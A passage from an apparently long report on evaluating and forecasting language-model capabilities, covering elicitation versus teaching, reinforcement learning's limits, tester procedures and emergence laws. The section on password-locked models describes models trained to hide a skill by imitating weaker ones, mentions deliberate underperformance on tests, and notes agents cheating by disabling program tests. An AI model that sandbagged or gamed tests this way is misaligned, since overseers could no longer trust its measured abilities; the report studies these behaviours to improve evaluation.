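| Help | Strong model, before and after | Weak model, before and after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General strategy advice | 30%, 55% | 5%, 7% | The strong model had ability that the advice brought out |
| A detailed plan for each task | 30%, 75% | 5%, 65% | The plans contained most of the solutions |

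A large gain for the weak model is good evidence that the help supplied the ability. A small gain is less conclusive, because the weak model may be unable to follow the help.

When coaching means training the model, the most basic check is to test it on tasks it didn't train on. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and held back another 821. The first 150 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score from 9.9% to 26.1% on the training problems and from 10.2% to 25.1% on the held-out problems, so almost all of the gain carried over to problems the model hadn't trained on. The next 300 steps raised the training score by another 16.4 points, to 42.5%, but the held-out score by only 3.2 points, so anyone who looked only at the training problems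 would have greatly overestimated the model.

Testing on held-out tasks of the same kind can't show whether the model already had the skill, because a model that has just learned a general method will also do well on them. Testing on a different subject rules out some explanations. If training on biology questions raises a model's history score, new biology facts can't be the reason, but the training may still have taught a general exam skill.

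A tester can also vary the amount of help and plot the gain. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does this by limiting how many of a model's parameters the training can change. Training just 10–100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can hold only 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. That is too little to teach a model much mathematics or science, so the model must already have had most of what produced the gain. A gain that appears only after a lot of training is more ambiguous, because the model may have been learning the task or the training method may have been inefficient.

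### Measuring how much a model had to learn

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They count how many bits of information about a task a model takes from its training examples and can use on new ones.

The calculation starts with the model's loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. The loss is 0 bits if the model was certain of the right answer, 1 bit if it gave it a 50% chance and 3 bits if it gave it a one-in-eight chance. The tester records the loss on each training example just before the model trains on it. Excess description length, or EDL, is then

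EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example, n is the number of examples and L is the fully trained model's average loss on new examples. The sum shows how surprising the answers were as the model learned. The subtracted part is the surprise that would remain if the trained model met the same number of new examples.

Random answers are a useful control. If the answers are coin flips, encoding each one takes about 1 bit during training, and encoding each new one afterwards still takes 1 bit. EDL is then about zero, even if the model has memorised every training example.

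An invented case, simplified from two of the paper's toy models, shows how EDL can distinguish two models with identical scores. The tester draws from 100 statements at random, with repeats, and the model must reply "1" or "0" to each. Model A has already learned which statements are true, but not whether "1" means true or false. Model B has learned what "1" means, but not which statements are true. Both score 50% at first and 100% after enough training.

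Model A needs only one example to learn the task. Its loss is 1 bit on that example and zero afterwards, so its EDL is 1 bit however long training continues. Model B has a loss of 1 bit on each statement it hasn't seen before. After 50 examples it has seen about 39.5 different statements on average and is still guessing on the other 60.5, so its average loss on a randomly drawn question is 0.605 bits. Its EDL is 39.5 − 50 × 0.605, or about 9 bits.

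| Training examples | Model A: EDL (bits) | Model A: EDL per example | Model B: EDL (bits) | Model B: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.020 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.010 | 27 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.005 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.002 | 96 | 0.19 |

Model A has a small EDL, and its EDL per example only falls, a pattern that Donoway and colleagues propose as a sign of elicitation. Model B has a large EDL, and its EDL per example rises before it falls, which they propose as a sign of teaching.

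They report that experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama, Qwen and TinyStories models showed the same patterns. In one experiment, they taught a model multiplication before measuring how much information it needed for a related task. The information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from the one typical of teaching to the one typical of elicitation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers added the missing knowledge themselves. *Bits That Count*, which tests the measure on several families of models, also finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to elicit a large part of a model's best performance.

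EDL should suit train-before-test well, because a tester can calculate it from the training losses and a held-out test. If one model in a comparison has a much higher EDL than the others, the coaching may have taught it the task while only eliciting ability the others already had. But a model that needs to learn both an answer format and a skill learns the format quickly, which produces an early fall in EDL per example that looks like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. EDL also depends on the learning rate and other training settings, so these must be the same for every model. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that matters most for recent models.

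### How training makes a rare answer common

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, approach the problem through the probabilities of a model's possible responses. Reinforcement learning usually rewards good responses while penalising the model for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result of such training is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β),

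where R is the reward for a response and β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula comes from minimising

average energy + β × KL divergence,

where energy is the reward with its sign reversed and KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Physicists minimise an expression of the same form, called free energy. Supervised fine-tuning fits the scheme too, if a response has low energy when it is more common in the demonstrations than in the base model's own output.

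The formula shows how training can greatly improve a model's results without adding any ability. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn nothing, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A base model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would become right 96% of the time, but one that was right once in a billion attempts would become right only about 0.002% of the time. In practice the second model would do even worse, because training would almost certainly never sample a correct answer to reward.

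Li and Liu therefore define elicitation and creation by the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice with limited sampling and search, which they call its accessible support. Training is elicitation if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creation if it enlarges the set. If the base model sometimes finds the answer to a question when given many attempts, later improvement on that question is probably elicitation. Creation usually requires something that changes how the model reaches its answers, such as search, feedback on intermediate steps, tools or demonstrations from a stronger model.

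On this view, the type of training alone is not enough to tell whether a model gained a new ability. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if its examples come from a better model, while reinforcement learning may only amplify abilities the model already has. Li and Liu also warn that comparisons of the two methods are often unfair. If reinforcement learning uses a grader to find rare successes, it should be compared with fine-tuning on successes selected by the same grader, not on ordinary demonstrations.

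The paper offers definitions and an argument but no new experiments. Its line between elicitation and creation depends on how many attempts someone can make and check. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, that success is within reach for a company that can make 1,000 attempts and check them automatically, but not for a user who tries once. The same improvement could therefore count as elicitation for the company and creation for the user. A forecaster who uses the distinction should state the number of attempts and how successes will be identified.

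### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Repeated attempts are also the basis of the best-known experiment on this question. Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using a measure called pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. To estimate pass@k for a problem, the tester samples n answers, counts the c correct ones and calculates the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a correct one:

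pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Yue and colleagues argue that if reinforcement learning adds ability, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model even when both get many attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The pattern was similar on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For the Qwen2.5-7B model trained on olympiad-level problems, longer training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within many attempts.

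| Training steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-out problems, pass@256 (%) | MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | MATH-500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Another comparison covered individual problems. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved.

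The trained models give less varied answers, which may explain part of their narrower coverage. Raising their temperature until their answers were about as varied as the base model's closed only part of the gap. By contrast, a model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every value of k, which fits Wang and Heckel's finding that distilled models kept their lead after equal coaching.

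#### How strong the evidence is

A model can reach a right answer by luck, and more attempts make this more likely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit a given answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning and found a similar pattern on the 18 that were left. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. For the base model, five of the six clear cases included at least one valid solution. Results were also similar on programming problems, which are harder to solve by luck because a program must pass a set of tests.

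The evidence that training narrows coverage is weaker than the evidence that it adds little. At k = 256, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model on MATH-500, and three of the six also scored above it on the held-out olympiad problems. These differences are small, but they don't fit the paper's summary that base models consistently score higher when k is large. The claim that all of the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base model also goes beyond the evidence. One analysis behind it checked whether the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but it used only two AIME problems.

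The improvement at k = 1 partly reflects a low starting point, as in the papers that Chandak and colleagues checked. Yue and colleagues deliberately used no worked examples, and the base model often produced badly formatted or meaningless answers. Its MATH-500 score was about 30 points lower than in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test. The low starting point supports the view that the training mostly brought out existing ability, as does the finding that random rewards can raise some models' scores.

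#### The case that training can go further

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue and colleagues, mostly studied open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and its own training runs used a few thousand problems at most. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities if the training follows a curriculum, which is an ordering of the problems, usually from easier to harder.

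A simple calculation shows why that might work. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is only 0.02%, and training on the whole task would almost never produce a success to reward. But if the model practises the steps on easier problems until it gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the whole task 36% of the time. You could call this elicitation, because the base model could already do each step half the time, or creation, because it could almost never complete the whole task.

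Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can take part in creating abilities in this way, but they credit the whole system of rewards, search and interaction. Yue and colleagues also limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that better exploration, much larger training runs and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. In one experiment, raising the number of sampled answers per problem from 8 to 32 improved the trained model's performance at high k, although the base model still overtook it eventually.

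These conditions are most likely to hold for agents, because they work through many steps and receive feedback from their tools. Lambert's example of o3's unusual way of searching the web also supports this. Results from small models answering one mathematics question at a time are therefore weak evidence about the newest agents.

#### What the dispute means for a forecast

If Yue and colleagues are right, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts is a rough ceiling on the scores of later versions trained with reinforcement learning from the same base, though those scores can stay well below it. In their experiment, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1% on the held-out problems, while the best version after 450 steps had a pass@1 of 28.3%. All six algorithms they compared stayed more than 40 points below the ceiling. A forecaster would therefore have a useful but imprecise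 range for the next version's score, probably between today's score and 69%. Improvement would be most likely on problems that the current model solves occasionally.

If reinforcement learning can add much more ability, even a well-coached model's results don't show the most its successor could do. The successor may solve tasks that the current model failed every time. A forecaster who treats the current results as a limit will then underestimate progress, and by more as developers spend more on this kind of training.

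A forecaster can collect evidence on which view fits a particular kind of task. They first list the tasks that the current model never solves in, say, 256 attempts with coaching, then count how many of those tasks a successor built on the same base solves reliably. If the successor solves many of them, the forecaster has good reason to add an allowance for new ability to later forecasts. A few successes would prove little, because a model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2% (at 95% confidence).

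### Models trained to hide a skill

Testing whether coaching misses ability is hard because nobody normally knows how much ability a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this with the kind of password lock that *The Elicitation Game* later used. Their models imitated a much weaker model unless given the password, so the researchers could measure the hidden ability by scoring the models with the password.

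The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering MMLU questions. For the first three, which need longer answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution.

Training on one part of a task also unlocked other parts. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from a subject that had not been locked did little to restore the locked abilities. A tester should therefore choose coaching examples close to the real test.

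The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the coached models did better than Llama but often stayed well below their hidden level, no matter how many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. This is a particular problem for forecasting because the best available demonstrations for a new frontier model will often come from older models or from people who are less skilled at the task than the model. Such coaching could hold down the newest model's score and make a trend look flatter than it is.

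Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. It recovered most of the hidden performance in code writing and error explanation when the locked model's weak behaviour still earned some rewards. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. When the locked model produced random tokens, there were no successes to reward.

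*The Elicitation Game* compared more methods and used a second kind of lock, which disrupts the model's internal activations when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions under both kinds of lock. Activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs, did not. On a code-writing task with the second lock, only fine-tuning worked. A tester who can only write prompts should therefore be less confident that a low score means low ability, especially when the task requires long answers.

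Real hidden abilities may be harder to find than these. The researchers had trained the models to perform well with the password, which may have made the skill easier to recover. Most of the locks were also added by light fine-tuning of a finished model. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock in from the start of training, and unlocking then took two to four times as much data. That is still a small amount, but the models had only 18 million parameters. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which none of these experiments observed directly.

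### Working procedures for testers

METR's testing guidelines describe a routine for finding ability that a test of an AI agent might miss. The tester first makes sure the model can follow instructions and use its tools, and next gives it the best available scaffold. The tester then runs the agent on a set of development tasks, reads the failed attempts and sorts them by cause.

Some failures are trivial, like the early quitting that METR calls spurious. An attentive person can spot and correct them without expert knowledge. They recur and mostly err in the same direction. Examples include refusing the task, waiting for approval from a human who isn't there, and losing half the instructions to a software bug. Other failures, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix. The tester tries to reduce both kinds on the development tasks, and can stop after fixing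 every trivial failure and either dealing with all the other major causes or dealing with the top five and finding that new ones appear.

In the final test, the tester repairs only trivial failures and any others that the rules allow, and counts the rest as failures. METR allows three kinds of repair. The tester can fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it and continue from the same point, or count the attempt as a success.

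These options can give quite different scores. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 20 for trivial reasons and fails 40 for real ones. Its score is 40% without repairs and 60% if the trivial failures count as successes. Rerunning those 20 tasks after repairs gives 50% if the agent completes half of them, as it did with the other 80. Rerunning is usually better for a forecast, because counting repaired attempts as successes favours models with many trivial failures. Older models probably have more of these failures, so counting them as successes could make progress look slower than it was.

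METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the final test suggests that the tester fitted the scaffold too closely to them. Frequent failures on easy tasks suggest that the coaching is inadequate, and occasional successes on very hard tasks may be lucky guesses. METR suggests checking the whole procedure by running it on a familiar model and, ideally, on one with a password lock. If the lock changes the final score, the procedure is missing some of the model's ability.

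UK AISI's checklist for its own experiments covers similar ground in less detail. Researchers set a suitable baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot first. They look for and fix egregious failures, and try the standard prompting techniques before concluding that a model can't do something. They also report methods that didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute thinks that strong elicitation of today's models could be a way to predict future ones with few resources, but presents this as a promising idea, not an established result.

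NAAIMES also recommends checks on the test itself. A provider may serve a model in a degraded form, for example with less precise weights, so testers should compare a few early results with published scores and investigate any large difference. They should also read transcripts for cheating, such as finding the answers online or disabling the tests that check a program, because an average score won't show whether a gain came from cheating or successful coaching. Testers should record each change to the prompt or settings, why they made it, and how the score moved.

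At the end of METR's procedure, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking this claim by asking a second team to try to beat the score, and by comparing the projected performance with what agents eventually achieve.

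## Predicting when an ability will appear from fine-tuned weaker models

On some tasks, every model available today scores no better than chance. Later models may still do better, since some abilities have appeared after a run of chance-level scores. A forecaster who only extends the trend in zero-shot or few-shot scores would miss such an ability. On a four-option test, that trend is a flat line at about 25%, which predicts that every future model will be guessing too. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

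Fine-tuned scores contain more information because task training lets weaker models rise above chance, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found on MMLU. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to make forecasts in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of task data, measured how far each amount moved the point at which the ability emerged, and extrapolated back to where it would emerge with only a few examples in the prompt.

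### Measuring strength by pretraining loss

Snell and colleagues measure a model's strength by its pretraining loss, its average loss when predicting the next token of ordinary text. They use natural logarithms, so the loss is in nats. A loss of 1.8 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 17% for the correct token, and a loss of 1.7 nats to 18%. A higher loss means a weaker model, so an ability that emerges at a higher loss appears earlier as models improve.

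Work such as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the reason for using loss instead of size or compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of data. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. Scores on eight of the tests improved steadily from the start, but scores on MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese equivalents stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

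Forecasters can save a lot of money by using checkpoints, the versions of a model saved partway through one pretraining run, instead of training a series of weaker models from scratch.

Snell and colleagues describe a model's score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss and E is the point of emergence. While L is above E, the score stays at B, the level of chance. Once L falls below E, the score rises by A for each further nat of improvement. Fine-tuning on D examples moves the point of emergence to

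E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are numbers to estimate from the data. More examples give a higher E, so weaker models can do the task.

### An invented forecast

Suppose that k = 0.02, α = 1 and C = 1.70, that chance is 25%, and that A is 200 points per nat. The strongest model available has a loss of 1.80.

| Examples | Point of emergence (nats) | Score of the model with loss 1.80 |
|---|---|---|
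| 8, in a few-shot prompt | 1.74 | 25% |
| 250, by fine-tuning | 1.81 | 27% |
| 1,000, by fine-tuning | 1.84 | 33% |
| 4,000, by fine-tuning | 1.87 | 38% |

With only the few-shot score, the forecaster would know that the model can't do the task but not how close it is to doing it. The fine-tuned scores show that its loss is already below the level at which models fine-tuned on 250 examples start to succeed. Extending the curve down to eight examples predicts that models will start to succeed from a prompt alone once their loss drops below 1.74. At a loss of 1.70, the predicted few-shot score is 33%.

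The forecaster can't observe E directly, so Snell and colleagues fit both formulas at once to the scores of many fine-tuned checkpoints. They give most weight to the smallest training sets, often a few hundred examples, because these are closest to the few-shot case. They treat a few-shot prompt as equivalent to fine-tuning on the same number of examples. This assumption is convenient and has no theory behind it, but the forecasts changed very little when they replaced that number with anything from a single example to ten times the number in the prompt.

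### How well the forecasts did

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's first LLaMA models. They used MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical. With few-shot prompting, every checkpoint of the 3-billion-parameter model scored at or near chance, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models rose above chance by the end of training. The researchers made each forecast from six to nine checkpoints of the small model and used the larger models to find the point where the ability actually emerged.

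| Test | Predicted point (nats) | True point (nats) | Error (nats) | Longest successful warning (multiple of compute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 |

To measure how far ahead they could predict emergence, the researchers repeated the forecast with fewer and fewer of the later checkpoints until it failed. On MMLU, they could still predict emergence using only checkpoints trained with less than a quarter of the compute of the first model to show the ability. They note that OpenAI has forecast performance across a 1,000-fold increase in compute, but on a task where its models already scored above chance.

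They count a forecast as successful if it falls within 0.1 nats of the true point. That margin is fairly generous, since it equals the gap between the 13-billion and 34-billion-parameter models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family. The errors in the table are all below 0.1 nats, but the method's 90% intervals contained the true point on only two of the four tests, narrowly missing it on MMLU and CoLA. Four tests are too few to establish how reliable the intervals are, but a forecaster should probably widen them.

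The forecasts can also break down with slightly less data. Leaving out the last of the nine checkpoints raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985 nats. The researchers had drawn two random samples of examples for each amount of training data. On the same test, using only one set of samples gave an error of 0.035 nats, while using only the other gave 1.557. A forecaster would probably notice errors this large, because the forecast would imply that the ability should have appeared long ago or that it requires an implausibly low loss. Moderate errors are more dangerous because they can make a forecast seriously wrong without making it look strange. For example, leaving out the last two checkpoints on CoLA produced an error of 0.165 nats.

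It is sensible to repeat the fit several times, leaving out one checkpoint or one set of examples each time, and to distrust any forecast that changes much. It would also help to test the method first on an ability that has already emerged in the same family of models.

### Why prompts are not enough

Giving models five worked examples instead of none did not noticeably move the point of emergence on MMLU. Prefix tuning, which trains artificial prompt tokens and leaves the model's weights unchanged, did not noticeably move it either. It did raise the scores of models that were already above chance. Even the most restricted version of LoRA, a method that allows only simple changes to the weights, moved the point about as far as full fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues suggest that changing the weights may be necessary to move the point, though they did not try prompts with hundreds or thousands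 of examples.

If every model scores at chance, coaching them with prompts may give a forecaster no more information than a zero-shot test, so the forecaster has to train them instead.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up learning it. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a hint from much smaller models learning simple skills, such as repeating a sequence. They took the attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens a model draws on, from a checkpoint that had just acquired the skill and imposed them on the previous checkpoint. This recovered most of the performance, so the previous checkpoint already had nearly everything else it needed. If benchmark abilities work in a similar way, a little fine-tuning might supply the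 missing attention patterns, but nobody has shown this for MMLU or GSM8K.

In the same study, Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing of emergence depends partly on a model's random starting weights. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, they compared ten training runs that differed only in those weights. The skills appeared at different times, and never appeared in some of the smaller models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, reports similar variation between runs on multiple-choice questions. Snell and colleagues fitted their forecasts to checkpoints from a single run, so their intervals can't account for this variation. The variation may be small for a broad benchmark, since their three model sizes, each trained in a separate run, reached the point of emergence at about the same loss.

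### Whether the metric creates the jump

Some researchers argue that emergence is an artefact of how testers score answers. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its tokens are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 40% to 60% to 80%, and the tokens are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 1% to 8% to 33%. The score appears to jump even though the underlying skill improves smoothly.

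A lecture from Stanford University (2026) describes a test of this idea with four OpenAI models on addition and multiplication. The prediction was that a jump in accuracy would disappear if testers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct the answer. The lecture presents the results as evidence that the choice of metric matters, but raises doubts about whether many of the abilities people care about depend smoothly on the probabilities of individual tokens.

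On some tests, the jump remains with a smoother metric. Du and colleagues measured the probability their models gave the correct option on MMLU and its Chinese equivalent, and it also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern with a continuous measure on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. But a model can improve its Brier score without learning any answers, just by becoming less confident in its guesses. On a four-option question, a model that always puts 100% on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75.

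For a forecaster, this dispute mostly affects which method to use. If a finer metric rises smoothly and has a stable relationship with the score of interest, extrapolating it is simpler than fine-tuning dozens of checkpoints. If the finer metric is also flat, the emergence law can still be fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores.

### Forecasting from rare successes

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will usually look incapable in a test that allows one. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, therefore let models make up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 GSM8K problems. They used the Pythia family of open models, which has up to 12 billion parameters, and fitted

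−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀/C^α,

where C is pretraining compute. E₀, C₀ and α depend on k, the number of attempts, and E₀ is not the point of emergence here.

For one attempt or 100, Schaeffer and colleagues could forecast the largest model's success rate reasonably well if the fit included models with at least a hundredth of its compute. The error was then about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate, so for a true rate of 5%, the prediction would fall between 3.7% and 6.7%. That hundredfold gap in compute is much larger than the emergence law's fourfold gap, but the two figures measure different things, because Schaeffer and colleagues predicted a success rate and their fit could include models already above chance.

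They also tried predicting from the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution, which a tester can measure even if the model never succeeds. The relationship had nearly the same parameters when fitted only to models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the forecasts were only about as accurate as those from compute. Someone forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet would also have to predict what probability it will give to the reference solution, which adds another source of error.

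Repeated attempts don't help with multiple-choice tests, because random guesses soon include the right option. Probabilities are also harder to use on these tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* attributes much of the difficulty to the wrong options. A model's choice depends on the probability it gives to every option, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one.

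Some other methods address a different problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy directly from compute but excludes models that score less than 5 points above chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes forecasting an ability from simpler proxy tasks that correlate with it, which requires finding a suitable proxy first. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) uses an internal warning sign to predict when a model will learn a particular copying mechanism during training.

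For a task with checkable written answers, a forecaster should probably start with many attempts per problem and turn to fine-tuning if successes are still too rare to measure. Fine-tuning is the better choice for a multiple-choice test.

### A forecast for harder programming problems

Snell and colleagues also predicted when models would begin to solve APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems, but they could not check this forecast. With a two-example prompt, LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved almost none of the problems, and the largest solved 0.16%. After fine-tuning the models on different amounts of APPS data, the researchers predicted that the ability would emerge about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model.

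They converted this into a model size by reading the losses of four LLaMA 2 models off a published graph and fitting a curve to them. The most likely size was about 325 billion parameters, with a range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. A second way of estimating the uncertainty gave a range of 225 to 830 billion.

Meta never released a larger LLaMA 2 model, so the forecast remains untested. All the LLaMA 2 models were trained on the same amount of data, so going from 70 to 325 billion parameters would take about 4.6 times the compute. That is slightly more than the largest increase over which earlier forecasts succeeded. The fit also used only three models, the fewest that Snell and colleagues think could work.

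The 325-billion-parameter figure applies only to LLaMA 2's training recipe, which Meta reportedly had not optimised for code. The recipe matters a lot, since the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solves most of SWE-bench Verified with about a tenth as many parameters.

### Using the method on current models

The biggest obstacle is that models from different families can have the same loss but different abilities. MMLU performance emerged at a loss of about 2.2 in the models of Du and colleagues and at 1.81 in the first version of OpenLLaMA. Part of the difference comes from measuring loss on different text, but thresholds can differ even on the same text. When Snell and colleagues measured two versions of OpenLLaMA on the same web pages, the ability emerged at a loss of 2.23 in the first version and 2.32 in the second, which had different pretraining data. The method correctly predicted that the ability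 would emerge at a higher loss in the second version, so a developer could use it to compare pretraining data with little compute. But a forecaster who applied the first version's threshold to the second would have expected the ability too late.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier research that loss corresponds to ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. This rule is useful within one generation of models, but developers often change their data for the next. Snell and colleagues warn that loss may also no longer correspond to ability when a model is trained on another model's outputs.

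Even with fixed data, scores can follow a trend that the emergence law doesn't fit. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On some of the others, scores rose and then fell, which the law can't represent. Scores on CommonsenseQA, one of the tests on which Snell and colleagues succeeded, followed a clean trend in one research group's experiments but rose and then fell in another's. The two groups' experiments differed in the number of answer options, among other things.

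Turning a predicted loss into a compute budget or a release date adds more uncertainty. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that curves relating loss to scale are unreliable for small models unless researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. The researchers could not estimate the curve reliably with 16 combinations of settings at each model size, and needed 256 for an accurate estimate. A developer usually already has good curves for its own models, along with the checkpoints, losses and weights that the method needs. Outsiders can apply the method only to open models whose developers publish several checkpoints or sizes trained on the same data.

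The emergence law predicts when a base model will succeed from a short prompt, but companies release models that have had extensive post-training. If that training includes many examples of the task, the ability may appear much earlier. In the invented forecast, the model with a loss of 1.80 seems incapable from a prompt but scores 33% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. A forecaster who expects the next developer to include such examples should use the point of emergence for 1,000 examples rather than the point for eight. The point for 1,000 is also safer to watch when the ability is dangerous, because someone with the weights could do the fine-tuning themselves.

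Agents are the hardest case. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may be less effective when a task combines many different skills. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues make a similar point about long tasks and propose measuring broader abilities, such as persistence and adaptability, as possible early signs of autonomy. If a task needs several skills that emerge at different losses, the weakest skill may keep the score near zero, and training examples for the whole task may not show which skill that is.

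The closest attempt so far is *Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning*, which fitted an emergence law to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B on SWE-bench. Fine-tuning raised success rates from 5% to as much as 44%, and the fitted curves explained 95% of the variation in scores for the Llama model and 99% for the Qwen model. Those percentages of explained variation measure only how well the curves fit these two small models. A convincing test would be to forecast when a larger model from the same family will begin to succeed without fine-tuning, and then run that model to check the forecast.

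## Extending a trend to the next generation of models

When several existing models can already do part of a task, a forecaster can fit a curve to their scores and extend it to the next model, without needing an emergence law. Differences in how much help those models received can change the forecast more than the choice of curve does.

### Choosing a curve

A straight line through past scores eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often fit a sigmoid instead:

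score = σ(ax + b).

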